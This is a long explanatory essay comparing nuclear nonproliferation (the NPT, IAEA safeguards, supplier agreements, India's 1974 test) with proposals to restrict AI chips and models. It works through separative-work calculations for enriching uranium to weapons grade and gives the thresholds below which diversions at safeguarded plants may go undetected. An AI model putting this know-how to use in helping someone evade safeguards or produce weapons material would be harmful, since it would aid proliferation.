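# Separating civilian benefit from military capability in nuclear and AI nonproliferation

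## The nuclear bargain and the question it raises for AI

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to keep the number of states with nuclear weapons small. Its main legal instrument is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and kept the right to civilian nuclear technology such as power stations and research reactors. Nuclear technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications, and both start from the same uranium. The bargain therefore works only if suppliers can provide civilian technology without also providing the means to build a weapon.

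Governments and researchers are asking whether a similar bargain could work for artificial intelligence. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips since October 2022, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes those controls as the start of a "de facto non-proliferation regime". Separating civilian from military use is difficult because the chips a government might want for weapons research would also run AI in its hospitals and banks.

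### What Eisenhower offered

On 8 December 1953, US President Dwight D. Eisenhower spoke to the United Nations General Assembly. Much of the address, published as the Eisenhower Library's *Atoms for Peace* (1953), concerns the danger of nuclear weapons. The United States had by then carried out 42 test explosions, and its atomic bombs were more than 25 times as powerful as the first ones. The Soviet Union had the bomb too. Eisenhower also conceded that other states, "possibly all others", would eventually learn what the nuclear powers knew.

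Secrecy could not work for long if the knowledge was going to spread, so his proposal dealt with material. The governments "principally involved", including the Soviet Union, would give uranium and fissionable material (material whose atoms can be split to release energy) from their own stockpiles to a new International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency would guard the material and allocate it to agriculture, medicine and above all electricity, for what he called the "power-starved areas of the world".

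The development plan was also a disarmament plan, since any fissile material given to the bank would no longer be available for weapons programmes. Eisenhower admitted that the first contributions would be small, but he saw a great advantage in being able to begin without the quarrels that a worldwide inspection system would cause.

Almost none of this happened as Eisenhower described it. In *Looking back* (1987), David Fischer, who worked at the agency from its first year, wrote that Eisenhower had four tasks in mind for it: to draw down the superpowers' stocks of fissile material, share those stocks out for peaceful use, check that they stayed in peaceful use, and act as the world's clearing house for nuclear information. By 1957 none of the four was likely to happen soon. The superpowers were not disarming. There was a glut of nuclear material, and competitive nuclear power was much further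 off than Eisenhower had supposed, so few countries would have needed the bank. A UN conference in Geneva in 1955 had already revealed almost all the secrets of nuclear technology.

Nuclear material crossed borders in those years, mostly through direct deals between governments. Some shipments came with American checks, and Fischer noted that others had no checks at all.

### An agency with two jobs

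Negotiations over the IAEA took four years and had to overcome initial Soviet opposition. Bernhard Bechhoefer, an American official who took part, judged that their success was their most significant feature (*Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1959). The Statute took effect on 29 July 1957, after 26 countries had ratified it (World Nuclear News, *IAEA celebrates 60th anniversary*, 2017).

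The IAEA's Statute gives the agency two jobs. The first is to "accelerate and enlarge" atomic energy's contribution to peace, health and prosperity. The second is to ensure, "so far as it is able", that the agency's assistance does not further any military purpose. The same agency therefore has to help a country build a reactor programme and check that its help is used only for civilian purposes.

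Safeguards are the accounting and inspections by which the agency checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. At first, under the Statute, they covered only what the agency had supplied or arranged, plus whatever states asked it to cover. A country that built a reactor with its own uranium did not have to accept inspections. For several years, in Fischer's words, the agency "had no safeguards and nothing to safeguard", and it worked on technical assistance and medical and industrial isotopes. It first applied safeguards to a facility in 1959, at a Japanese research reactor, and carried out its first inspection in Norway in 1962.

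American and Soviet views on safeguards began to converge in 1963 as the two countries' interests changed. This allowed the agency to draw up a complete safeguards system and take over checks that supplier countries had been running themselves. Under the NPT, the agency then had far more to inspect.

The agency has never had the power to punish anyone. According to Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) in *Governing dual-use technologies*, inspectors report to the agency's Board of Governors, which can refer a suspected violation to the UN Security Council, and only the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force. Wasil and colleagues also count the agency's help with peaceful nuclear energy among the reasons that states join, so on their view this help is part of what persuades states to accept inspections.

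### What the treaty requires

States began signing the NPT on 1 July 1968, and it came into force in 1970. It now has 191 parties. Its eleven short articles, available in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), divide states into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states are those that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state, regardless of what it may be able to build today.

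Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make them. Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive nuclear weapons, not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, and not to seek help in making them. Both articles also cover "other nuclear explosive devices", so a state cannot avoid these obligations by claiming that its device is for a civilian purpose such as digging canals.

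Article III provides for verification by requiring each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, whether produced domestically or imported. This closed the gap in the 1957 Statute. The five nuclear-weapon states have no equivalent obligation under the treaty. Article III also bars all parties from providing nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards. The safeguards are meant to avoid hampering the parties' economic or technological development.

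Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a promise that made the rest of the treaty easier to sign. It recognizes an "inalienable right" of all parties to develop "research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes", to be exercised "without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II".

That last phrase makes the right conditional. A state that is building a bomb, or seeking help to build one, is in breach of Article II, and it cannot defend the programme under Article IV by saying that it produces electricity. But the condition concerns what a state is doing and why, and does not ban specific equipment. A government can own very sensitive equipment, including plants for enrichment (raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction), and still truthfully say that it has manufactured no weapon. Carl Robichaud, who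 works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, wrote in Asterisk in 2023 that the treaty's leeway lets states stay compliant while coming within "a screw's turn" of a weapon.

In the second paragraph of Article IV, all parties undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Those able to do so are also to co-operate in developing nuclear energy elsewhere, with consideration for poorer regions. This goes beyond permission, but the wording is vague, and it would be hard to read it as obliging any particular supplier to make any particular sale.

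Article VI covers the weapons that already existed. Every party undertakes to "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards an end to the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament. The obligation is to negotiate, and it has no deadline. Non-nuclear-weapon states gave up something definite and verifiable, and whether they got fair value in return has been disputed since the treaty began.

The treaty also lets a party withdraw under Article X, on three months' notice, if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. On 12 November 2026 Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader, asked the authorities to study withdrawal, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026). Iran remains a party for now. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that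 the treaty's five-yearly review conference ended in May without an agreed document for the third time in a row. The treaty's legal obligations still apply.

Still, the bargain has lasted longer than most predictions suggested. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. Nine have nuclear weapons today. Robichaud in Asterisk credits the treaty along with security guarantees, sanctions and a growing norm against acquiring the bomb. He thinks the treaty was "more signal than barrier" in its early years. So anyone who wants to copy the NPT for another technology should be careful about how much of the result they attribute to the treaty's text.

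### Chips, training and weights

A modern AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program for combining them. The program takes a question encoded as numbers and computes an answer by multiplying and adding those numbers with the weights. Developers set the weights by training the model rather than by hand. During training, the model makes a prediction about a piece of data, and the training program measures the error and slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that would have reduced it. This process repeats an enormous number of times.

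Training a leading model is a large project that takes months. The weights stay fixed when the model is run afterwards. Each request takes only a small amount of computation, but a popular service handles so many requests that the total becomes enormous too.

Training and running AI models consist mostly of the same arithmetic, and AI chips are built to do a great deal of it at once. Developers link thousands of these chips together in data centres. The processing capacity used for either job is called compute. A country short of compute will therefore struggle both to build advanced models and to serve other people's models to its own population on its own machines.

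Model weights are a file, so a thief or a developer who wants to share them can copy them at almost no cost, and anyone with the file and enough compute can run the model. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects that come from a handful of suppliers, which is why people who want to control AI so often start with them. Robichaud identified the limiting factor for a bomb as highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and for AI as "most likely computational resources", housed in clusters that outsiders can locate and observe.

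A customer can also use a model without holding the chips or the weights. In hosted access, the provider keeps both and the customer sends requests over a network. The NPT has a similar provision. In the 1960s, engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions for civil works, and Article V promised non-nuclear-weapon states the "potential benefits" of such explosions at a low charge. Because Article I forbids the five nuclear-weapon states to transfer the devices or control over them, they could have provided these benefits only as a service.

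AI nonproliferation is policy that limits which states or groups can obtain advanced AI or the means to build it. This definition covers two different projects. The first aims to keep advanced AI from terrorists and criminals. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that the spread of AI that is skilled at hacking and virology would make it easier for "rogue actors" to cause a catastrophe. Few people would consider it a drawback that such groups also lose the benefits of AI.

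The other project aims at whole countries, and what the excluded ones lose is hard to ignore. Under the "Secure Chips Agreement" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, for example, states that make and keep verifiable commitments about how they handle chips may buy the most advanced ones in quantity, while states outside the agreement face restrictions. "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, combines restrictions on non-participants with domestic regulation and a promise to share AI's benefits broadly.

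### Three questions for the comparison

The usual objection to drawing lessons for AI from the nuclear record is that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw such lessons and found the objection common. She answers that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That seems right. The objection is also somewhat weaker when AI is compared with nuclear technology as a whole, including reactors, because the NPT had to deal with a civilian good as well. The remaining differences have to be examined one at a time.

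Outsiders can help distinguish civilian uranium from military uranium by measuring its enrichment, since most reactor fuel contains a few percent uranium-235 and weapons material about 90 percent. In a pair of blog posts on Atoms for Peace, Hatz and a co-author point out that AI has no obvious "weapons-grade" equivalent. They would rather limit dangerous capabilities, which evaluators could test for, than rely on restricting hardware alone. Robichaud goes further and doubts that the line between civilian and military use is the main one to draw, because safety researchers worry just as much about powerful civilian systems that do not do what their makers intended. If he is right, some permitted civilian systems would still be dangerous even if civilian and military AI could be perfectly separated.

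A country denied nuclear power can burn coal or dam a river instead, with some drawbacks. It is less clear what a country denied compute would use instead, or how much of the loss hosted access could make up for. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn that restricting dual-use AI tools to stop a small number of bad actors can deprive the public of their benefits. They are writing about what governments let companies release, but the concern also applies to a rule that covers a whole country.

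Suppliers have different grounds for refusing access to nuclear technology and to AI chips. Non-nuclear-weapon states consented to their restrictions by joining the NPT, and in return Article IV gave them a written right that they can invoke against suppliers. Chip controls rest on the national laws of the United States and on the cooperation of a few producers such as Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. The states they exclude have signed no such agreement and have no equivalent right to invoke. Hatz reports a warning from Emery-Xu and colleagues that control by a club of advanced states could deepen global stratification. Critics have made the same complaint about the nuclear regime, even though it has a treaty with nearly universal membership.

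## How nuclear controls separate fuel from weapons material

Before anyone had built a nuclear power station, American officials knew that civilian and military nuclear work would be hard to separate. In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants to study how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, concluded that peaceful and military development were for much of their course "interchangeable and interdependent".

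If so, a treaty that banned bombs but let every country run its own plants would depend on each government keeping its word. The consultants first hoped inspectors could solve this. They cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, the kind of factory that then enriched uranium, would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and track where scientists, and probably students, were working. Barnard and colleagues doubted that good scientists would want such a job, and thought inspectors who did no research would miss new ways of cheating. They also feared that mutual suspicion would give governments a reason to cheat. They concluded unanimously that inspection alone offered "no prospect of security".

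### Safe and dangerous activities

The consultants proposed that an international authority should own and run the dangerous parts of the industry and leave the rest to countries and companies. Violations would then be much easier to recognise. If only the authority may mine uranium, anyone else's uranium mine is a violation, whatever its stated purpose, and nobody has to wait for evidence of how the uranium was used. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, calls such a mine a "red light" in its chapter on international rivalry.

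The consultants then had to decide what the authority should own. In their next chapter, also at Atomic Archive, they classed an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough fissionable material of the right quality, and turning that material into a weapon. Uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives all counted as dangerous. An activity was safe if, even with little supervision, its operators physically could not use it to help make a bomb. Radioactive tracers for medicine and research easily met this standard, as did small research reactors. Power reactors were marginal, and the consultants accepted them as safe only if they ran on "denatured" fuel, held no extra uranium or thorium that could turn into new weapons material, and had some supervision.

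Safe reactors still depended on dangerous plants, because only those plants could make their fuel. The consultants estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous reactor. They also warned that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed" as the technology changed.

### Why denaturing disappointed

Denaturing means adding another isotope of the same element to weapons material, so that the mixture still works in a reactor but makes a poor explosive. Isotopes of one element have the same chemistry and differ in mass, so removing the denaturant takes an isotope separation plant rather than ordinary chemical processing.

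People outside the government made too much of denaturing. Less than two weeks after the report came out, twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer, signed a statement in the Department of State's *State Department response to questions of atomic material* (1946) to correct what they called "public misunderstanding." In the full text that the Department gave to the press, they estimated that a country would need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, or only months if it already had a plant. Some denatured materials could still explode, though much less effectively. Denaturing could therefore delay a country, but nobody could count on even a year's delay without good reason to believe that no separation plant already existed.

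Denaturing proved workable for uranium but not for plutonium. Ordinary reactor fuel is in effect denatured uranium because it consists mostly of uranium-238, the natural denaturant. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA classes all plutonium as usable in weapons unless at least 80 percent of it is plutonium-238, an isotope that makes up only a small share of the plutonium in spent power-reactor fuel.

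The wider plan also failed. The United States took an amended version to the United Nations in June 1946, but the Soviet Union would not accept it, and countries built their own plants. The NPT later relied on national ownership with international inspection, the combination that the consultants had rejected.

### From reactor fuel to weapons-grade uranium

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Reactor fuel is usually enriched to 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium to about 90 percent. The IAEA classifies enriched uranium below 20 percent as "low enriched" and uranium at 20 percent or more as "high enriched". It calls high enriched uranium direct-use material because a state could make a weapon from it without enriching it further. The 20 percent line is a convention with a basis in physics. A bomb needs more uranium at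 lower enrichment, and below about 20 percent the device becomes impractically large.

An enrichment plant splits its uranium feed into a product with more uranium-235 and a remainder with less, called the tails. To do this, modern plants spin uranium gas in centrifuges. Each centrifuge enriches the uranium only slightly, so operators connect many of them in a cascade. Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make weapons material if the operators feed the product through again or rearrange the connections.

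Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. The measure rests on a value function,

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)),

where x is the fraction of uranium-235. V is zero for an equal mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. The separative work is the value of everything that leaves the plant minus the value of everything that enters it:

Separative work = P × V(product) + T × V(tails) − F × V(feed),

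where P, T and F are the masses of product, tails and feed in kilograms.

Suppose a plant makes 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent uranium-235 from natural uranium at 0.711 percent, with tails at 0.3 percent. All the uranium-235 in the feed must end up in the product or the tails. The feed must therefore be (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) = 218.25 kg, which leaves 217.25 kg of tails. V is 1.7578 for the product, 5.7713 for the tails and 4.8689 for the feed. The separative work is 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 units.

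The same job can be divided into two stages. The first stage makes reactor fuel at 4 percent, again with 0.3 percent tails, which takes 5.276 units per kilogram. The second stage enriches that fuel to 90 percent and leaves tails at 0.711 percent, the same as natural uranium, so the operators can return them to the first stage without loss. Each kilogram at 90 percent requires 27.15 kg of fuel. Making that fuel takes 143.2 units, and the second stage takes only 49.7. The total is still 193, and about three-quarters of the work is done by the time the uranium is ready for a power reactor.

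Most of the work comes early because enrichment mostly means removing uranium-238, and most of it is gone by the time the fuel reaches 4 percent. The table extends the calculation to the 20 percent threshold, using the same assumption about tails.

| Uranium-235 content | Uranium-238 left per kg of uranium-235 | Separative work done per kg of final product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 140 kg | 0 | 0% |
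| 4% (reactor fuel) | 24 kg | 143 | 74% |
| 20% (IAEA line) | 4 kg | 177 | 92% |
| 90% (weapons-grade) | 0.1 kg | 193 | 100% |

A government could shorten the second stage by using more fuel. If it left tails at 2 percent, it would use 44 kg of fuel for each kilogram of product instead of 27, but it would need only about 34 units of further work.

Enriching uranium to fuel grade takes about three-quarters of the separative work needed to reach weapons grade. A country that buys its fuel and has no enrichment plant cannot do the remaining quarter. A country with a plant would still need to turn the product into metal and have a weapon design that works. The plant is the main danger, because a country that can make its own fuel already has more than enough enrichment capacity to make weapons material.

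Fuel enriched to just below the 20 percent line is a harder case, because more than nine-tenths of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade has already been done. The nuclear industry calls it high-assay low-enriched uranium, and some new reactor designs would use it. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) responds to an article in which Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists examined whether this fuel could help a country build a bomb.

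### Plutonium from spent fuel

A country with reactors can get weapons material without enriching uranium past fuel grade. When uranium-238 in the fuel captures a neutron, it turns into plutonium-239 after two radioactive decays. Reactor fuel is mostly uranium-238, so an ordinary power reactor produces plutonium even when it is run only to generate electricity. Plutonium makes up about 1 percent of the spent fuel.

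The plutonium is hard to use while it remains in the spent fuel because it is mixed with fission products, the intensely radioactive fragments of split atoms. To reprocess the fuel, operators working behind heavy shielding cut it up, dissolve it in acid, and separate the plutonium and leftover uranium from the fission products. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, operators can separate them chemically, without centrifuges.

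Reprocessing has a civilian purpose because operators can mix the plutonium it separates with uranium to make new fuel. But it also brings a country much closer to a weapon. The IAEA estimates that a state would need one to three months to turn plutonium in spent fuel into metal bomb components. The estimate drops to one to three weeks for separated plutonium oxide or fresh fuel that contains plutonium.

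### Counting the material

The IAEA judges how serious missing nuclear material is using the significant quantity, the approximate amount large enough that it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for high-enriched uranium. For low-enriched uranium it is 75 kg of uranium-235, because a state would have to enrich the material further to use it in a weapon. The figures allow for losses in manufacturing.

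Moore explains that a bomb can be made with less than a significant quantity, though people often describe that amount as the minimum. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted that number, it would have to inspect plutonium about twice as often, and member states already underfund it. Moore concludes that a state might be able to divert enough for a weapon without crossing the agency's threshold.

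The figure for low-enriched uranium also looks generous given the enrichment arithmetic. If a state enriched 4 percent fuel containing 75 kg of uranium-235 as in the two-stage example, it would end up with weapons-grade material containing about 62 kg of uranium-235, which is more than two significant quantities before losses.

The agency also aims for "timely detection", which means noticing a diversion before the state could finish making bomb components. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the time allowed for detection should roughly match the time needed to convert the material into those components. The IAEA's estimates of conversion time are cautious because they assume the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. They range from 7 to 10 days for plutonium or high-enriched uranium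 metal to 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore have reason to visit a store of separated plutonium far more often than a store of fresh reactor fuel.

The routine method is accounting. Each plant keeps records of the nuclear material in a defined area. Operators calculate how much should be there by taking the last measured stock, adding what has come in and subtracting what has gone out. They then measure how much is there. The difference is called "material unaccounted for", and inspectors check it with their own measurements. Inspectors also use seals and cameras, and look for tricks such as dummy fuel assemblies or material borrowed from another site for the inspection.

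At most reactors this works well, because fuel arrives and leaves in assemblies that inspectors can count. Accounting is harder at plants that handle uranium or plutonium as liquid, gas or powder, because some material sticks to pipes and filters and every measurement has an error. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 0.2 percent in the material balance at an enrichment plant and about 1 percent for plutonium at a reprocessing plant. If a reprocessing plant handles 1,000 kg of plutonium between stocktakings, 1 percent is 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. By standard statistics, a loss must be about 3.3 times the uncertainty, or 33 kg, for accounting alone to give inspectors a 95 percent chance of detecting it with a 5 percent false alarm rate. More frequent stocktaking, cameras and seals help, but large plants remain difficult to monitor.

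Accounting also cannot reveal a plant that a state never declared. After inspectors found undeclared material and activities in the early 1990s, the IAEA drew up the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement that gives it more information and wider access. For a state that has both this protocol and full safeguards, the agency can conclude that all nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. For India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT, its conclusion covers only the items under safeguards, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports.

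In law, even full safeguards separate nuclear explosives from all other uses, including military ones. A non-nuclear-weapon state may take material out of safeguards for a non-explosive military purpose, such as fuel for a submarine's reactor, if it agrees terms with the IAEA and declares that it will not use the material in a weapon.

### Supplying reactors and withholding the sensitive plants

If every country with a reactor also had its own enrichment and reprocessing plants, nonproliferation would depend heavily on inspection. A large power reactor uses about 20 tonnes of fuel a year. An enrichment plant built to supply that fuel at 4 percent enrichment must provide about 105,500 units of separative work annually. With the same capacity, it could make almost 20 significant quantities of weapons-grade uranium a year from natural uranium. If it started from finished fuel, one significant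 quantity would take less than five days' worth of that capacity. A real attempt would take longer, because engineers would have to reconfigure the plant and wait for it to settle. Still, other governments might have little time to act even if inspectors detected the change promptly.

In practice, suppliers have sold reactors and fuel but held back enrichment and reprocessing. The customer gets electricity but cannot further enrich the low-enriched uranium or reprocess the spent fuel it holds, and inspectors can check both by counting assemblies. This arrangement achieves most of the separation between civilian and military use, and it restores part of the 1946 plan. If a country has agreed to have no enrichment plant, finding one there is itself a warning. Hosted access to AI has a similar structure.

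The United States writes such conditions into nuclear cooperation agreements, known as "123 agreements" after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It has negotiated them with 50 countries, the IAEA and Taiwan, according to the National Law Review's *United States Opens a New Chapter in Civil Nuclear Cooperation With the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. An agreement does not oblige anyone to sell anything, and American companies still need a licence for each export.

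The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2025) lists nine conditions for an American agreement with a non-nuclear-weapon state. The recipient must accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, and safeguards on American supplies must continue permanently. It may not use those supplies for explosives or any other military purpose, or transfer them without permission. It also needs American consent to enrich or reprocess supplied material or material produced in an American-supplied reactor. If the recipient explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement, the United States may demand the return of everything it supplied and any plutonium produced with it, though the recipient might refuse.

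The United States can also consent to reprocessing. In 1988 it gave Japan 30 years' permission to send spent fuel to Europe for reprocessing, and it separately approved shipping the plutonium back by sea. India may reprocess American-supplied fuel in new plants under IAEA safeguards. When American officials judge a request to reprocess in a newer plant, the law requires them to give most weight to whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before the other country could turn the material into a bomb. This test, known as timely warning, follows the same principle as IAEA detection times, and separated plutonium does poorly on it.

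The consent requirement has a large gap because it is tied to American material and equipment. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance* notes that a standard agreement does not stop a country from getting enrichment technology elsewhere and using it on uranium from another supplier. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) closed this gap in its 2009 agreement, in which it "voluntarily forswore" both enrichment and reprocessing, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit. It then built four power reactors that run on imported fuel, so it still gets nuclear electricity.

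Nonproliferation specialists call the UAE's promise the "gold standard" and want other customers to make the same promise. American law does not require them to, and the agreement Saudi Arabia signed in July 2026 does not include it, according to NPR's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026).

### Fuel take-back and the fuel bank

A customer without a reprocessing plant still builds up plutonium in its spent fuel, and it might build a plant later. Fuel take-back addresses this by requiring the customer, as a condition of supply, to return the fuel after use, once it has cooled enough to travel. Russia agreed to such an arrangement in 2005 for Iran's power reactor at Bushehr. Take-back appeals to customers because it rids them of long-lived waste, but few suppliers offer it for power reactors because most governments would meet strong opposition at home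 if they imported that waste. The United States has mostly confined take-back to fuel from research reactors, some of which ran on high-enriched uranium.

Countries that give up enrichment also have to trust their suppliers. A supplier might cut off deliveries over a political dispute unrelated to weapons, and a government that fears this has a legitimate reason to want its own enrichment plant. The IAEA set up a fuel bank in Kazakhstan to weaken that reason. NTI started it with an offer of $50 million in 2006, and the United States, the European Union, the UAE, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan also contributed. The uranium arrived in 2019.

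The bank is much smaller than the one Eisenhower had in mind. It holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly what one large reactor needs for its first load of fuel. A country can buy from it if its normal supply has failed for exceptional reasons and it cannot find fuel on the market. The country must have full IAEA safeguards and a clean record under them, but it does not have to renounce enrichment. When the agency's board approved the bank in 2010, it preserved each member's right to develop its own fuel production. Many developing countries had suspected that fuel guarantees were meant to persuade them to give up that right.

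A buyer with an enrichment plant could turn 90 tonnes of uranium, even at 4 percent enrichment, into more than 100 significant quantities of weapons-grade uranium. So the bank adds little risk when its customers have no such plant, but its rules do not guarantee that they will never get one. It also offers only modest insurance, because a stock of that size could not keep several countries' reactors running through a long supply cut-off.

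## What happened when peaceful nuclear technology was shared

Suppliers attached few of these conditions to their first reactor exports. Many of the conditions date from after 1974, when India exploded a nuclear device whose plutonium came from a research reactor Canada had helped it build.

### India's "peaceful" explosion

In 1956 Canada agreed to build India a 40-megawatt research reactor at Trombay, near Bombay, as development aid. The reactor was named CIRUS, for "Canada-India Reactor" and "US", because the United States sold India about 19 tonnes of heavy water for it. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them, so a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium. Its owner needs neither an enrichment plant nor a foreign supplier of enriched fuel. India soon made fuel for CIRUS itself.

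A reactor of this kind makes roughly one gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat. Running at full power for 250 days a year, CIRUS would produce about 10 kg, more than the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg. Its operators could also remove the fuel early, before much of the plutonium-239 had turned into heavier isotopes that make a bomb harder to design. India opened a reprocessing plant at Trombay in 1964 and could then separate the plutonium.

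India had promised both suppliers that it would use the reactor, its products and the heavy water for peaceful purposes only. Neither contract defined "peaceful" or provided for inspections, and the IAEA did not yet exist. American officials told India in 1970 that they would not regard any nuclear explosion as a peaceful use. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, gave Indira Gandhi a similar warning in 1971, and she replied that there was no need to interpret the agreements for a hypothetical case.

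On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device underground at Pokhran that it described as a peaceful nuclear explosion. India maintained that it had kept its word, because the United States and the Soviet Union also had programmes to use nuclear explosions for engineering. India had not joined the NPT, so Article II did not bind it. Canada cut off nuclear cooperation with India. The US State Department at first denied that American heavy water had played any part but conceded in 1976 that it probably had. Raja Ramanna, the physicist who led the project, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

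Better detection would not have helped much, because both suppliers knew about the reactor and the reprocessing plant. They had relied on India's promise of peaceful use, and India could decide for itself what counted as peaceful.

The suppliers responded by adding rules about equipment and material. In 1974 they drew up a "trigger list" of items they would export only under IAEA safeguards, and began the meetings that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets voluntary guidelines for sensitive exports. The American conditions on consent and return come largely from a law Congress passed in 1978 in reaction to the test. According to Asterisk, the US Central Intelligence Agency listed ten more countries that might follow India. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did, and South Africa later dismantled its weapons.

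### Explosions as a service

India's explanation was less odd in 1974 than it seems now, because the NPT treats peaceful nuclear explosions as a benefit worth sharing. Article V called for an international body to arrange the explosions at a price that excluded research and development costs, and for negotiations to begin as soon as possible after the treaty came into force.

The United States carried out 27 nuclear test explosions for civilian purposes between 1961 and 1973. One of them, in Nevada in 1962, dug a crater about 390 metres wide. Three others fractured rock to release natural gas, but the gas was slightly radioactive and there was no market for it. The Soviet Union set off more than 120 explosions up to 1988. Its engineers used them to put out burning gas wells, create underground storage and send shock waves through the ground for geological surveys.

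Inspectors could not separate peaceful nuclear explosives from weapons. An engineer digging a harbour needs a device that releases an enormous amount of energy and is small enough to lower down a shaft, and a weapons designer wants much the same thing. Reactor fuel differs from weapons material in its enrichment, but explosives could be controlled only by restricting who held them, so the nuclear-weapon states were to keep custody.

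The nuclear-weapon states kept custody of the explosives used for peaceful excavation, but they still learned about weapons from using them. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for peaceful explosions in 1976, they capped each explosion at 150 kilotons, the same limit they had set for weapons tests. With a higher limit, either country could have tested a larger weapon by presenting it as a peaceful explosion.

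The IAEA held technical meetings on peaceful nuclear explosions and set up a small office in 1975 to handle requests for them. No state ever carried out such an explosion for a non-nuclear-weapon state, and governments never concluded the special agreement that Article V of the NPT called for. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has still not come into force, prohibits all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones. In 2000 the NPT's parties agreed to interpret Article V in light of that ban.

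Non-nuclear-weapon states probably lost little, because the engineering uses turned out to be worth much less than their advocates had hoped. But nobody knew that in 1968, and the treaty gave these states no remedy if the service never arrived.

### Does Article IV cover enrichment?

Article IV does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, and the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter thought governments had interpreted it far too broadly. In *Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules* (1976), he objected that a state could lawfully collect separated plutonium, or other material ready for weapons, and stop just short of assembling a bomb. Other governments could learn through safeguards on such material that a state had broken its promise, but too late to act.

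Wohlstetter read the words "in conformity with Articles I and II" as limiting the right to activities that inspectors can safeguard with timely warning. A power reactor running on low-enriched uranium would pass this test, but a stockpile of separated plutonium would fail. He also thought that countries would lose little by giving up plutonium fuel, because it was not economical.

Wohlstetter's rule might have made the NPT safer, but it is hard to find in the treaty that governments signed, and the treaty's history is good evidence against his reading. When the US Senate considered the NPT in 1968, William Foster, who headed the American arms control agency, testified that neither enrichment nor stockpiling fissionable material would violate Article II if it was under safeguards and part of a peaceful programme. In 2010 the treaty's parties agreed that each country's choices about its fuel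 cycle, which includes enrichment and reprocessing, should be respected.

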